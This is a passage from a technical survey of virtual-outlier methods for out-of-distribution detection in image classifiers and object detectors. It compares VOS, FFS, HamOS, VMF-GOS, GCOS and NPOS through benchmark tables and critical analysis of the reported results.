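| VOS | 49.1 | 84.8 | 38.5 | 88.1 |
| ViM | 39.3 | 91.4 | 39.3 | 91.6 |
| LaRD | 15.8 | 96.6 | 8.6 | 97.7 |

ViM combines features with logits, and LaRD measures how typical the activations of an intermediate layer are. The LaRD figures are inflated because they are the best of three versions, but the gap is too large for that to explain. VOS training may still improve the features. ViM's FPR95 on COCO dropped from 39.3% to 32.3% when Montoya and colleagues applied ViM to the VOS detector.

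Energy was a poor outlier score on YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, two detectors designed for real-time use, when neither was trained with outliers. With PASCAL VOC and the near COCO data, its AUROC was 57.0% on YOLOv8 and 68.1% on RT-DETR, compared with 86.5% on Faster R-CNN. These two detectors score each class separately instead of making the classes compete through a softmax, which may make their energies less informative. VOS might fix this because it trains the energy directly, but its success on Faster R-CNN is not evidence that it would.

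Lee, Park and Kang explain part of the ranking by the layer that each score uses. Their method, PLUM, is a Mahalanobis detector with two changes. It takes features from the last stage of the backbone, averaged over the box and scaled to length one, and it ranks each box only against ID boxes of similar size that also touch, or also don't touch, the edge of the image. The second change matters because distances vary with box size, so a single threshold rejects too many small known objects and too few large unknown ones. They tried the same distance at several layers and averaged the AUROC over COCO and OpenImages:

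| Layer | PASCAL VOC, one threshold (%) | PASCAL VOC, by box type (%) | BDD-100k, one threshold (%) | BDD-100k, by box type (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last backbone stage | 74.2 | 93.0 | 94.4 | 96.3 |
| Penultimate layer | 58.5 | 65.0 | 87.8 | 86.6 |
| Logits | 78.0 | 76.9 | 86.8 | 84.1 |

VOS samples its outliers in the penultimate layer. On PASCAL VOC, Gaussians fitted to that layer separate known from unknown objects poorly, even after the correction for box size, while Gaussians fitted to the backbone features separate them well. The Mahalanobis detector's failure on PASCAL VOC, which earlier cast doubt on the Gaussian fit, therefore seems to depend more on the layer than on the Gaussian shape. The VOS test of an earlier layer could not have shown this, because it moved back only one fully connected layer, where the corrected AUROC is even lower, at 60.2%. The penultimate layer may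 still contain useful information that distances don't capture, so outliers placed there could still help.

On PASCAL VOC, PLUM had an FPR95 of 44.16% for COCO and 29.25% for OpenImages. On BDD-100k, it had 24.35% for COCO and 13.87% for OpenImages. It beat VOS on all four pairings without changing the detector. The 29.25% needs some caution because, in that pairing, the source of an image could already be identified from empty boxes.

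### Finding unknown objects on the road

Ilyas and colleagues used the OoDIS benchmark and a similar dataset, LostAndFound, to test detectors on street scenes that contain both known objects and unexpected obstacles. FPR95 and AUROC require separate sets of ID and OOD images, so the researchers measured how well each detector located the obstacles.

They retrained VOS on nuImages and compared it with an ordinary detector whose every box they relabelled as unknown. Their own method, SynOE-OD, uses an image generator to paint unusual objects, from penguins to sofas, into street photographs. A second model checks each painted object and draws an accurate box around it, and the detector then learns "unknown" as one more class. The table gives the share of obstacles found, with the number of false boxes in brackets:

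| Test data | Ordinary detector | VOS | SynOE-OD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 25.5% (144) | 2.9% (17) | 85.2% (471) |
| RoadAnomaly | 60.9% (6,772) | 39.8% (2,359) | 57.3% (1,222) |
| LostAndFound | 28.7% (3,932) | 17.3% (921) | 64.6% (2,565) |

VOS found 16 of the 557 obstacles in RoadObstacle, but it also drew far fewer false boxes than the ordinary detector, so it was more conservative rather than simply worse. Part of the gap between VOS and SynOE-OD may come from the architecture, since SynOE-OD builds on DINO-DETR, a newer type of detector than Faster R-CNN, which Du and colleagues designed VOS for. However, training on virtual outliers could not have taught the detector to draw the missing boxes.

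SynOE-OD succeeds with an extra class, the option that did worst for VOS on PASCAL VOC and gave STUD an AUROC of only 59.40%. The difference is probably that a painted object exists in the image, so it trains every stage of the detector, including those that decide where to draw boxes. The method needs accurate boxes. Without the correction step, average precision, which reflects both finding obstacles and avoiding false boxes, fell from 46.9% to 1.3% on RoadObstacle. The choice of objects mattered much less. When Ilyas and colleagues removed the 20 painted categories that also occur in the test data, the ResNet-50 version lost at most 1.5 points on any of the three test sets.

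## Samplers built on other models of the feature distribution

Later samplers still build virtual outliers from the features of familiar data, but they model those features differently. Flow Feature Synthesis learns one density for all classes at once. HamOS starts with points between classes and moves them around a sphere. VMF-GOS samples from a ring around each class, and GCOS steps away from each class along directions in which that class's features hardly vary.

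### One density for all classes

VOS gives every class its own Gaussian, so an outlier from one class can land inside another. Flow Feature Synthesis (FFS), which Kumar and colleagues designed for object detectors, replaces the Gaussians with a single normalizing flow. This is an invertible neural network f that turns a feature z into a latent vector u = f(z) of the same size. Training adjusts f until the latent vectors of ID features resemble draws from a standard normal distribution. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of any feature:

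p(z) = N(f(z); 0, I) · |det J(z)|

N is the standard normal density and J(z) is the matrix of derivatives of f at z. The determinant of J(z) measures how much f stretches volume around z, and a region that f stretches gets a larger share of the probability.

To make an outlier, FFS draws latent vectors from the standard normal distribution and runs the network backwards to get features. It then computes p(z) for each feature and keeps the least likely.

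In one dimension, suppose f maps a feature z to the latent value 2z when z is negative and z/2 when z is positive. The familiar features are then concentrated to the left of zero and spread out to the right, an asymmetry that no single Gaussian can represent. A latent draw of −2 becomes the feature −1, with density 0.054 × 2 = 0.108. A latent draw of 1.5 becomes the feature 3, with density 0.130 × 0.5 = 0.065. FFS keeps the second feature because its density is lower, even though its latent value is closer to zero.

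If the determinant were the same everywhere, the least likely draw would simply be the one with the longest latent vector. The sampler would then face the thin-shell problem of VOS again, this time in the latent space. Kumar and colleagues compared four types of flow, two of which have this property, using PASCAL VOC as ID data and COCO as OOD data:

| Flow | Determinant | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
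|---|---|---|---|
| NICE | Constant | 48.23 | 88.46 |
| GIN | Constant | 48.31 | 88.36 |
| RealNVP | Varies | 45.76 | 88.95 |
| Glow | Varies | 44.15 | 89.71 |

The flows with a constant determinant did no better than VOS, which had an FPR95 of 48.22% when the same researchers ran it. This result is consistent with the geometry, although each figure appears to come from a single run.

FFS assumes that one smooth deformation of a Gaussian can describe every class. A continuous, invertible map cannot split a connected region into separate pieces, so the flow has to leave thin bridges of probability between classes even if no features lie there. Samples from these bridges have low density, so FFS may well select them. The flow that worked best was also fairly simple, with only two layers that deform the space. Adding more made detection worse, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to too little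 training data for the extra parameters.

The uncertainty loss in FFS also changes the flow, whereas the Gaussians in VOS only summarize recent features. The likelihood loss fits the flow to the ID features, while the uncertainty loss pushes the generated outliers away from them. Kumar and colleagues expect the two losses to balance near the edge of the data, but the resulting density is no longer purely an estimate of where ID features lie.

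### FFS compared with VOS and STUD

The main comparison with VOS uses PASCAL VOC and two detector backbones:

| Backbone | Method | FPR95 (%), COCO | FPR95 (%), OpenImages | AUROC (%), COCO | AUROC (%), OpenImages | mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetX | VOS | 47.77 | 48.33 | 89.00 | 87.59 | 51.5 |
| RegNetX | FFS | 44.15 | 45.08 | 89.71 | 88.29 | 51.8 |
| ResNet-50 | VOS | 49.67 | – | 88.43 | – | 48.9 |
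| ResNet-50 | FFS | 43.12 | – | 89.84 | – | 51.7 |

With RegNetX, FFS lowers FPR95 by a little over three points, which is two to three times the standard deviation between runs of VOS, and raises AUROC by 0.7 points. The gap is wider with ResNet-50, but FFS also raises mAP by 2.8 points there. It is not obvious why a new outlier sampler would make a detector that much better at labelling known objects, so something else in the training may also have differed.

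Most of the improvement doesn't require a flow. VOS with cross-class rejection, which still uses Gaussians, had an FPR95 of 45.59% on COCO, almost two-thirds of the way from the researchers' own VOS result to FFS. The loss had a larger effect than the sampler. With the flow unchanged, replacing the logistic loss with a hinge loss raised FPR95 from 44.15% to 51.32%.

On video, FFS does without the neighbouring frames that STUD needs, and trains faster. On BDD100K it took 2.7 hours, against 11 for STUD. The detection results are mixed:

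| Training videos | OOD data | Backbone | FPR95 (%), STUD | FPR95 (%), FFS | AUROC (%), STUD | AUROC (%), FFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | nuImages | RegNetX | 79.75 | 76.68 | 76.55 | 77.53 |
| YouTube-VIS | COCO | RegNetX | 81.14 | 83.06 | 74.82 | 76.37 |
| YouTube-VIS | COCO | ResNet-50 | 83.93 | 81.90 | 74.54 | 76.35 |

FFS has the better AUROC in every row but a worse FPR95 in the second. Its lead in FPR95 in the third row depends on a weak rerun of STUD, whose original paper reports 79.82% for ResNet-50 on these datasets.

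### Outliers on the boundary and beyond it

As noted earlier, Kumar and colleagues got better results from the least likely random draws than from outliers moved to the edge of the data. The procedure that moves them, projection sampling, lowers the density of each outlier o in small steps:

o ← o − τ ∇ log p(o)

Here τ is the step size. The steps stop once the outliers' average log-likelihood falls to that of the least likely ID feature. The researchers name the procedure after Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise at every step, but their printed update has no noise term.

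The test only loosely supports using outliers from farther out, because the stopping rule applies to the average. Two outliers with log-likelihoods 10 above and 10 below the threshold would satisfy it, though neither is at the edge. The researchers note this spread and blame it for the poor results with large numbers of outliers. The edge is also uncertain, since a single odd or mislabelled object can set the threshold.

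### HamOS: chains across a sphere

NPOS makes each outlier by adding noise to a training feature. In *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hengzhuang Li and Teng Zhang introduce HamOS, which generates outliers in chains, with each outlier starting from the previous one. HamOS assumes that the most useful outliers lie between neighbouring classes and differ in how unfamiliar they are.

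HamOS uses hyperspherical embeddings, with 128 dimensions for CIFAR-10. It pairs each class with its four nearest classes and starts a chain halfway between the two class centres. Each chain runs for five rounds, so 40 chains can supply up to 200 outliers per training step. The chains should visit a point z with a probability proportional to

P(z) = ½ (rᵤ(z) + rᵥ(z))

where rᵤ and rᵥ are the k-NN distances from z to the two classes.

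Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats −log P as the height of a landscape and the current point as a puck resting on it. Each round has three stages:

1. Give the puck a random push q.
2. Follow its motion over the landscape for a few short steps.
3. Accept the final position with probability min(1, exp(H_old − H_new)), where H = −log P(z) + ‖q‖²/2 is the puck's total energy.

A puck slows as it climbs, so its total energy hardly changes and the algorithm accepts nearly every move. This is the main advantage over a plain random walk, which has to take small steps or reject many proposals.

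The published settings make it doubtful that the slope of −log P guides the chains. In 128 dimensions, a random push is about 11 long, so with a step size of 0.1, each step turns the point through about 65°. The three steps in a round would carry it 194° around the sphere, to nearly the opposite side, and the next round would bring it roughly back. The slope would bend this path by only a degree or two. The code may scale the push differently, since the outliers in Li and Zhang's plot spread out between the classes.

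Longer chains would not concentrate the outliers in particular places either. In 128 dimensions, almost every point on the sphere is about √2 from any given feature, so P is nearly constant and the target distribution is close to uniform. Li and Zhang do not require the chains to reach that distribution, so the starting points and the number of rounds do much to determine where the outliers end up.

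A separate check keeps outliers from falling inside the classes. HamOS estimates the probability that a point belongs to each class and rejects the point if the highest probability is more than about 10% above its value at the start of the chain. These probabilities sum to one across the known classes, so the check measures how clearly a point belongs to one class, not how common such features are. It rejects points in the middle of a class but would accept the feature of a familiar image that is ambiguous between two classes.

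The sign of the loss printed for HamOS may be a misprint. HamOS minimises the average of log pⱼ over the classes, where pⱼ is the outlier's probability under class j, to make the outlier unlikely under every class. But the probabilities must sum to one, so the loss is lower when the outlier is assigned firmly to one class. With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of −0.69, while 0.9 and 0.1 give −1.20. Outlier exposure usually pushes the probabilities towards equality instead.

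Li and Zhang fine-tuned pretrained networks for 20 epochs and averaged the results over five OOD datasets for CIFAR and four for ImageNet:

| Method | FPR95 (%), CIFAR-10 | AUROC (%), CIFAR-10 | FPR95 (%), CIFAR-100 | AUROC (%), CIFAR-100 | FPR95 (%), ImageNet | AUROC (%), ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 42.37 | 91.42 | 58.55 | 81.40 | 45.96 | 87.92 |
| NPOS | 14.39 | 96.61 | 51.41 | 81.02 | 50.41 | 83.45 |
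| CIDER | 16.28 | 95.76 | 49.64 | 81.77 | 46.31 | 84.88 |
| HamOS | 10.48 | 97.11 | 46.68 | 83.64 | 44.59 | 88.59 |

HamOS has the best average on every benchmark. The most informative comparison is with CIDER, because HamOS uses the same two losses to arrange its classes, then adds the outliers and an ordinary classification loss. These additions lower FPR95 by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10, 3.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet. The VOS figure on CIFAR-10 is very unreliable because its standard deviation between runs is 21 points. On CIFAR-100, VOS did better than HamOS on two of the five OOD datasets, MNIST and LSUN.

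In near-OOD tests, HamOS beat every other method when CIFAR-10 was the ID data, but no method was consistently best on CIFAR-100.

On CIFAR-10, OOD images lay on average 79° from the nearest class prototype with HamOS, compared with 71° for NPOS and 59° for CIDER. The familiar classes were no tighter with HamOS than with CIDER, and they were slightly closer together. This suggests that the improvement came from OOD images lying farther from the prototypes, even though the network never saw any during training.

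### VMF-GOS: rings around rare classes

Fitting a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix requires many examples, which is a problem if some classes have very few. *VMF-GOS* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses long-tailed data, in which a few classes supply most of the images. Its test datasets, CIFAR10-LT and CIFAR100-LT, have 100 times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest. The smallest class in CIFAR100-LT has only five images.

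They describe each class with the von Mises–Fisher distribution introduced with NPOS, whose density is proportional to exp(κ μᵀz). In d dimensions, its normalising constant is

Z(κ) = κ^(d/2−1) / ((2π)^(d/2) I_(d/2−1)(κ))

Here I is a modified Bessel function, μ is the mean direction, and κ is the concentration parameter. At κ = 0, features spread evenly over the sphere, and larger values of κ cluster them more tightly around μ. Each class has its own κ, so classes can differ in width, whereas in VOS they all share one covariance. But each class must have the same spread in all directions around μ.

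The sampler relies on an approximation. If t = μᵀz is the cosine similarity between a feature and its class direction, the quantity

ξ = 2κ(1 − t)

follows roughly a chi-square distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom when κ is large. Its mean is d − 1 and its standard deviation is √(2(d − 1)). For each outlier, VMF-GOS does the following:

1. It draws ξ uniformly between two and three standard deviations above the mean.
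2. It converts ξ back into a similarity, t = 1 − ξ/(2κ).
3. It picks a random unit vector w at right angles to μ.
4. It returns the outlier tμ + √(1 − t²) w.

The sampler places points directly in a ring of low likelihood, so it does not need to draw thousands of candidates and discard nearly all of them. It makes the same number of outliers for rare classes as for common ones.

How thin the ring is, and how close to the class, depends on κ. These are the angles from the class direction in 128 dimensions:

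| κ | Typical ID feature | Ring of outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20° | 23–24° |
| 300 | 36° | 43–45° |
| 100 | 57° | 78–83° |
| 50 | 70° | 126–138° |

For tight classes, the ring lies just outside the data, as intended. At κ = 100 it is more than 20° beyond a typical feature, and at κ = 50 it is on the far side of the sphere. Below about 44, the formula can give a similarity below −1, which is impossible. The approximation thus requires κ to be large compared with the number of dimensions.

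κ is also hard to estimate for rare classes. If the true value is 100, the standard estimate from five features is about 150, because a mean direction fitted to so few features lies closer to them than the true mean direction does. That error would move the ring inward to about 62–65°, which happens to offset part of the approximation's error.

Peng and colleagues compare VMF-GOS mainly with methods designed for long-tailed data, some of which train on a large external collection of real images. Their tables do not include VOS or NPOS.

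| Method | External images in training | AUROC (%), CIFAR10-LT | Accuracy (%), CIFAR10-LT | AUROC (%), CIFAR100-LT | Accuracy (%), CIFAR100-LT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARL | No | 88.65 | 77.55 | 70.35 | 39.51 |
| EAT | Yes | 92.87 | 81.31 | 74.41 | 46.13 |
| PATT | Yes | 91.62 | 84.77 | 76.25 | 50.07 |
| VMF-GOS | No | 91.65 | 84.80 | 77.05 | 51.03 |

Matching methods that use real outliers would be a strong result for a sampler that uses none. But the average on CIFAR100-LT conceals large differences between OOD datasets. VMF-GOS had an AUROC of 98.38% on SVHN, 15 points above EAT, and was about 10 points below EAT on both Textures and Places365. (The researchers also report FPR95, but they define it as the share of ID images rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD images, so those values are not comparable with the others here.)

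It is unclear how much the virtual outliers contribute. Two of the three losses use them. The energy loss from VOS raised AUROC by 0.7 points on CIFAR10-LT and 1.2 on CIFAR100-LT. The contrastive loss had a larger effect on CIFAR10-LT, but it also pulls familiar features together, and Peng and colleagues did not test it without outliers.

The test-time score matters more. VMF-GOS uses ODIN, which slightly alters each test image to make the network more confident before scoring it. With the plain energy score instead, AUROC on CIFAR100-LT was 70.29%, compared with 71.53% for a network trained without any of the three losses. Training with these losses improved accuracy either way, but it improved AUROC only with ODIN.

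### GCOS: steps along low-variance directions

Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis (GCOS), by Karzanov and Detyniecki, displaces each outlier mainly in the directions where familiar features vary least. The assumption is that unfamiliar images differ from familiar ones in those directions. Janiak and colleagues found, for the Mahalanobis detector, that this assumption holds for some networks and not for others.

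For each class, GCOS finds the principal components of the features, which are the axes of the cloud in order of variance. It sets aside the leading components that together explain 90% of the variance. From the remaining ones it takes a direction v, either a single component or an average of several, and places an outlier at

z = μ ± αv

where μ is the class mean. The remaining task is to choose the step length α.

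GCOS takes its rule from conformal prediction, which measures how unusual a new example is by comparing its score with the scores of held-out calibration examples. GCOS computes the Mahalanobis distances of held-out ID features and finds their 95th and 99th percentiles. It then uses binary search to find the value of α at which the outlier would reach each percentile, and picks α at random between the two values. Conformal prediction's statistical guarantee requires calibration and test examples to be interchangeable. Karzanov and Detyniecki acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold here, because the network keeps changing and the calibration data influence its training.

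The percentiles come from real features, so heavy tails place the outliers farther out, which addresses one weakness of VOS. The outliers are also distributed very differently from those of VOS. If the features were Gaussian in 128 dimensions, the 95th and 99th percentiles would be at Mahalanobis distances of 12.5 and 13.0. A step along a single component would then put the outlier about 13 standard deviations from the mean in that direction and at the mean in the other 127. Because the features vary so little in that direction, the outlier can still be close to the class in Euclidean distance.

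The calibration needs a fair number of images per class. Karzanov and Detyniecki used about 600 per class for a set of coloured digits. The same split would leave about 14 per class for their dog-breed dataset, and with 14 scores, both percentiles fall between the two largest. A covariance matrix fitted to 14 feature vectors also has no variance in at least 115 of the 128 directions, so distances along those directions depend on a small constant added for numerical stability.

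The main experiments concern near-OOD data. The researchers trained on coloured digits, ten dog breeds, intact industrial objects and retinal photographs of diabetic eye disease. The corresponding OOD images were digits in swapped colours, similar breeds, damaged objects and other eye diseases. They report a headline result for each dataset and, in an appendix, averages over five runs:

| Dataset | AUROC (%), VOS | AUROC (%), GCOS headline | AUROC (%), GCOS five-run mean | FPR95 (%), VOS | FPR95 (%), GCOS headline | FPR95 (%), GCOS five-run mean |
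|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 94.71 | 99.50 | 92.90 | 18.50 | 1.00 | 23.50 |
| Dog breeds | 99.25 | 99.55 | 97.39 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 24.00 |
| Industrial objects | 80.37 | 95.61 | 98.71 | 70.77 | 23.08 | 3.08 |
| Retinal photographs | 70.52 | 79.23 | 76.60 | 80.00 | 73.00 | 80.00 |

GCOS beats VOS on every dataset in the headline figures. Its five-run means are worse than VOS's results on the digits and dogs, better on the industrial objects, and better on the retinal photographs only in AUROC. The means are more reliable for GCOS, but VOS has only one result per dataset, so the comparison is rough.

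Karzanov and Detyniecki also ran their sampler with the VOS loss, which comes close to isolating the placement of the outliers. On the retinal photographs, AUROC rose from 70.52% with Gaussian outliers to 80.05% with GCOS outliers. On the digits it fell slightly, from 94.71% to 93.21%, so the headline gain there came from the new loss or from a lucky run. (The printed version of that loss omits the minus sign from the energy and would train the network in the wrong direction.)

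On the standard benchmarks, the same swap of samplers brought no improvement:

| Training data | Sampler, both with the VOS loss | Mean FPR95 (%) | Mean AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian | 36.00 | 90.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | GCOS | 41.63 | 88.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian | 67.50 | 80.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | GCOS | 67.25 | 80.84 |

With its own loss, GCOS had an average AUROC of 94.3% on ImageNet-100, compared with 94.1% for VOS. The binary searches take longer as the number of classes grows. Generating the outliers for one batch took 36 milliseconds with 10 classes and 3.8 seconds with 1,000.

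## How much detection improves and what the placement of outliers contributes

Training with VOS or NPOS adds a loss to ordinary training and may change the training schedule. NPOS also changes the classification loss, and therefore the features. Any of these changes could lower FPR95, so an improvement over an ordinary network is weak evidence about where outliers should lie. Measuring the effect of placement requires moving the outliers while keeping everything else the same, and few researchers have done so.

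### VOS on CIFAR-10

Du and colleagues trained two network architectures on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over six OOD datasets:

| Method | FPR95 (%), WideResNet | AUROC (%), WideResNet | FPR95 (%), DenseNet | AUROC (%), DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 51.05 | 90.90 | 48.73 | 92.46 |
| Energy | 33.01 | 91.88 | 27.44 | 94.51 |
| Gram matrices | 27.33 | 93.00 | 23.13 | 89.83 |
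| VOS | 24.87 | 94.06 | 22.47 | 95.33 |

Compared with energy alone, VOS lowers FPR95 by 8.1 points on the WideResNet and 5.0 on the DenseNet. AUROC rises by 2.2 and 0.8 points, and accuracy on the WideResNet hardly changes. Most of VOS's improvement in FPR95 over softmax confidence comes from the switch to energy, which needs no outliers. The Gram-matrix score, which checks whether correlations between activations resemble those of training images, also needs no outliers and comes close to VOS in FPR95, but its AUROC on the DenseNet is much lower.

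These figures include no measure of variation between runs, and the gain has been hard to reproduce. When Isaac-Medina and colleagues retrained ordinary VOS five times on CIFAR-10, its FPR95 averaged 33.66%, about the same as energy alone in the table. Differences in the test data or training details may explain part of the discrepancy.

### Other sources of outliers

Du and colleagues also kept their object detector and replaced the Gaussian sampler with other sources of outliers. The training data were PASCAL VOC and the OOD data COCO:

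| Source of outliers | Loss on the outliers | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, scored by energy | – | 83.69 |
| Gaussian tails (VOS) | VOS loss | 88.70 |
| Plain Gaussian noise | VOS loss | 85.98 |
| Boxes that are probably background | VOS loss | 77.26 |
| Gaussian noise added to ID features | VOS loss | 68.02 |
| Trained noise added to ID features | VOS loss | 66.67 |
| Random background boxes | VOS loss | 66.03 |
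| All background boxes | VOS loss | 63.45 |
| Real images from OpenImages | Equal class probabilities | 90.18 |
| Images from a GAN | Equal class probabilities | 83.67 |
| Blends of known objects, two settings | Equal class probabilities | 61.23 and 63.99 |

The last three rows use a different loss, so they can't be compared directly with the others. Real images did best, but they came from a collection of everyday photographs much like the COCO test images. Their lead over VOS is also only slightly larger than the standard deviation across VOS runs.

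Plain Gaussian noise is the most informative comparison because it ignores the shape of the classes. It still provides a little under half of VOS's improvement over energy alone, leaving a gap of 2.7 points. If the noise result comes from a single run, and such runs vary as much as VOS runs do, the gap is about twice its standard error, so the Gaussian fit probably helps, but not by much.

Noise may work because it gives the network a fixed reference point. Du and colleagues don't specify its mean, but if the noise is centred on zero and fairly small, all 20 logits are close to zero (ignoring constant terms) and the energy is close to −log 20, or −3.0. The network then has to give real objects larger logits to separate them from the noise. VOS also generally pushes the network to do this, as the gradients showed earlier, and the effect hardly depends on where the edge of a class lies.

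Poorly placed outliers, by contrast, can make detection worse than using none. Creating them by adding noise to ID features lowered AUROC to 68.02%, more than 15 points below the detector without outliers. This is probably because random noise around a feature can't raise its energy on average, as explained earlier. The uncertainty head is trained on outliers with energies both above and below the real object's, so it may learn to treat very low energies as unfamiliar too, although these belong to the objects that the detector recognises best. VOS avoids this extra spread by sampling around the class mean instead of around individual features.

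NPOS places its outliers similarly but doesn't rely on energy, so this failure may be specific to combining that placement with an energy loss.

Background boxes also worked badly as outliers. Du and colleagues say the features of these boxes are too similar to those of known objects, which makes sense because a box around half a dog can count as background. Keeping only the boxes that the detector rated most likely to be background raised AUROC from 66.03% to 77.26%, still well below the result without outliers.

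### Separating the NPOS sampler from its loss

Tao and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled test of the two samplers. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet-100 with several combinations of outliers and losses. One of these, VOS with the NPOS loss, differs from NPOS only in the sampler:

| Outliers | Classification loss | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, scored by energy | Cross-entropy | 19.27 | 94.99 |
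| None, scored by k-NN distance | Cross-entropy | 17.91 | 95.16 |
| Gaussian tails (VOS) | Cross-entropy | 19.16 | 95.69 |
| Nearest-neighbour | Cross-entropy | 17.94 | 95.75 |
| None | Prototype loss | 32.68 | 94.62 |
| Gaussian tails (VOS with the NPOS loss) | Prototype loss | 15.08 | 96.77 |
| Nearest-neighbour (NPOS) | Prototype loss | 5.76 | 98.74 |

The printed results for VOS contain an error. The figures for the SUN and Places datasets are identical in both measures, and the four printed FPR95s average 20.23%, not the printed 19.16%. The printed average would be right if the FPR95 for Places were about 25.3%, so this looks like a copying mistake. Over five runs, the average FPR95 was 18.26% for VOS and 7.43% for NPOS.

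With the prototype loss, Gaussian outliers lower FPR95 from 32.68% to 15.08%. Replacing them with nearest-neighbour outliers lowers it further, to 7.43% using the five-run mean. About 70% of the improvement therefore comes from adding Gaussian outliers and 30% from placing outliers better. Measured by AUROC, the split is closer to 60% and 40%.

The benefit of placement depends on the embedding. With ordinary cross-entropy, nearest-neighbour outliers gave an AUROC of 95.75%, and VOS averaged 95.76% over its five runs. The two methods also differ in the head and the test score, so this comparison isolates the effect of placement less well, but it shows no benefit from nearest-neighbour placement on ordinary features. Neither method was much better than scoring the same kind of network by k-NN distance, without outliers.

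The comparison may also favour NPOS because its settings were better tuned. With the worst number of candidates in the test described earlier, NPOS did worse than VOS with the NPOS loss. Tao and colleagues report no similar search over settings for that version of VOS.

The paper emphasises a much larger drop in FPR95, from 41.87% to 5.76%, and attributes it to training with outliers because both networks use a softmax score. But the first network was trained with cross-entropy, and scoring it by k-NN distance already lowers its FPR95 to 17.91%. Changing the score alone therefore closes about two-thirds of the 36-point gap.

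### ImageNet-1k and training from scratch

On the full ImageNet dataset, with 1,000 classes, the advantage of nearest-neighbour placement almost disappears in AUROC:

| OOD data | FPR95 (%), CLIP without fine-tuning | FPR95 (%), VOS with the NPOS loss | FPR95 (%), NPOS | AUROC (%), VOS with the NPOS loss | AUROC (%), NPOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 32.08 | 28.99 | 16.58 | 94.62 | 96.19 |
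| SUN | 39.21 | 36.88 | 43.77 | 92.57 | 90.44 |
| Places | 44.88 | 38.39 | 45.27 | 91.23 | 89.44 |
| Textures | 58.05 | 61.02 | 46.12 | 86.33 | 88.80 |
| Average | 43.55 | 41.32 | 37.93 | 91.19 | 91.22 |

NPOS is better than the Gaussian version on plants and textures but worse on SUN and Places, the two collections of scenes, where it is also slightly worse than CLIP before fine-tuning. Its average FPR95 is still 3.4 points lower than the Gaussian version's, but a benchmark with more scenes would reverse the ranking. Tao and colleagues report no repeated runs for this dataset.

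They also trained NPOS from scratch, without CLIP, and obtained much larger gains over VOS:

| Training data | FPR95 (%), energy | FPR95 (%), k-NN | FPR95 (%), VOS | FPR95 (%), NPOS | AUROC (%), VOS | AUROC (%), NPOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.02 | 30.77 | 27.88 | 10.16 | 94.10 | 95.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.96 | 76.47 | 68.18 | 40.77 | 78.95 | 89.12 |
| ImageNet-100 | 70.05 | 50.09 | 56.99 | 31.13 | 88.65 | 93.93 |

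The NPOS networks trained for 500 epochs, while those behind the energy and k-NN scores trained for 100. On the CIFAR datasets, NPOS also started with a learning rate five times as high. The paper doesn't say how long VOS trained, and this comparison doesn't include a version of VOS with the NPOS loss. It also lacks a control network trained for 500 epochs with the prototype loss and no outliers.

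CIDER, which uses no outliers, comes closest to that control. On CIFAR-100 with k-NN scoring, its FPR95 is 46.89%, compared with 40.77% for NPOS and 68.18% for VOS. The embedding and the training schedule therefore probably account for most of the gap between NPOS and VOS.

### Near and far data in OpenOOD

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared about 40 methods on shared datasets. They chose settings on separate validation data instead of the OOD test sets, and averaged three training runs for each method on the three datasets below. Two of the researchers behind VOS and NPOS are among the authors, so careless reimplementation is an unlikely explanation for disappointing results. The table gives AUROC, including results on near-OOD data for three training sets:

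| Method | Outliers | CIFAR-10, near (%) | CIFAR-100, near (%) | ImageNet-200, near (%) | ImageNet-200, far (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | None | 88.03 | 80.27 | 83.34 | 90.13 |
| Energy | None | 87.58 | 80.91 | 82.50 | 90.86 |
| VOS | Gaussian tails | 87.70 | 80.93 | 82.51 | 91.00 |
| CIDER | None | 90.71 | 73.10 | 80.58 | 90.66 |
| NPOS | Nearest-neighbour | 89.78 | 78.35 | 79.40 | 94.49 |
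| Outlier exposure | Real images | 94.82 | 88.30 | 84.84 | 89.02 |

VOS performed almost the same as the energy score alone. On near-OOD data, the two differed by at most 0.12 points, well within the variation between runs. The only clear gain was on far-OOD data for CIFAR-100, where VOS had an AUROC of 81.32% and energy 79.77%. On far-OOD data for CIFAR-10, VOS was slightly worse, with 90.83% against 91.21%.

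NPOS, by contrast, changes the network's features a lot, and its results depend on the test. On ImageNet-200, it was more than four points better than softmax confidence on far-OOD data but almost four points worse on near-OOD data. It also did worse than VOS on near-OOD data for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200.

The embedding is a more likely cause of this weakness than the outliers, since CIDER uses no outliers and has the same weakness. A loss that pulls each class into a tight cluster may also pull in unfamiliar classes that resemble it. On CIFAR-100, NPOS was five points better than CIDER on near-OOD data, so its outliers may have reduced the weakness. CIDER's additional dispersion loss could also explain this difference.

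Outlier exposure was best on all the near-OOD data, but on the CIFAR datasets it had the advantage that its real outliers came from classes similar to those in Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-OOD test sets. On far-OOD data, its AUROC for CIFAR-100 was 81.41%, about the same as VOS's, and for ImageNet-200 it was two points lower than VOS's. Real outliers are therefore not necessarily better than virtual ones when the unfamiliar images look nothing like the real outliers.

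### Outliers with a frozen encoder

In class-incremental learning, Miao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenCIL*, tested outlier methods without letting them change the features. After each group of classes, they froze the trained encoder and fine-tuned an additional classifier on top for ten epochs, then used it to score test images. Differences between methods therefore can't come from the encoder. The table averages their results over four incremental-learning models:

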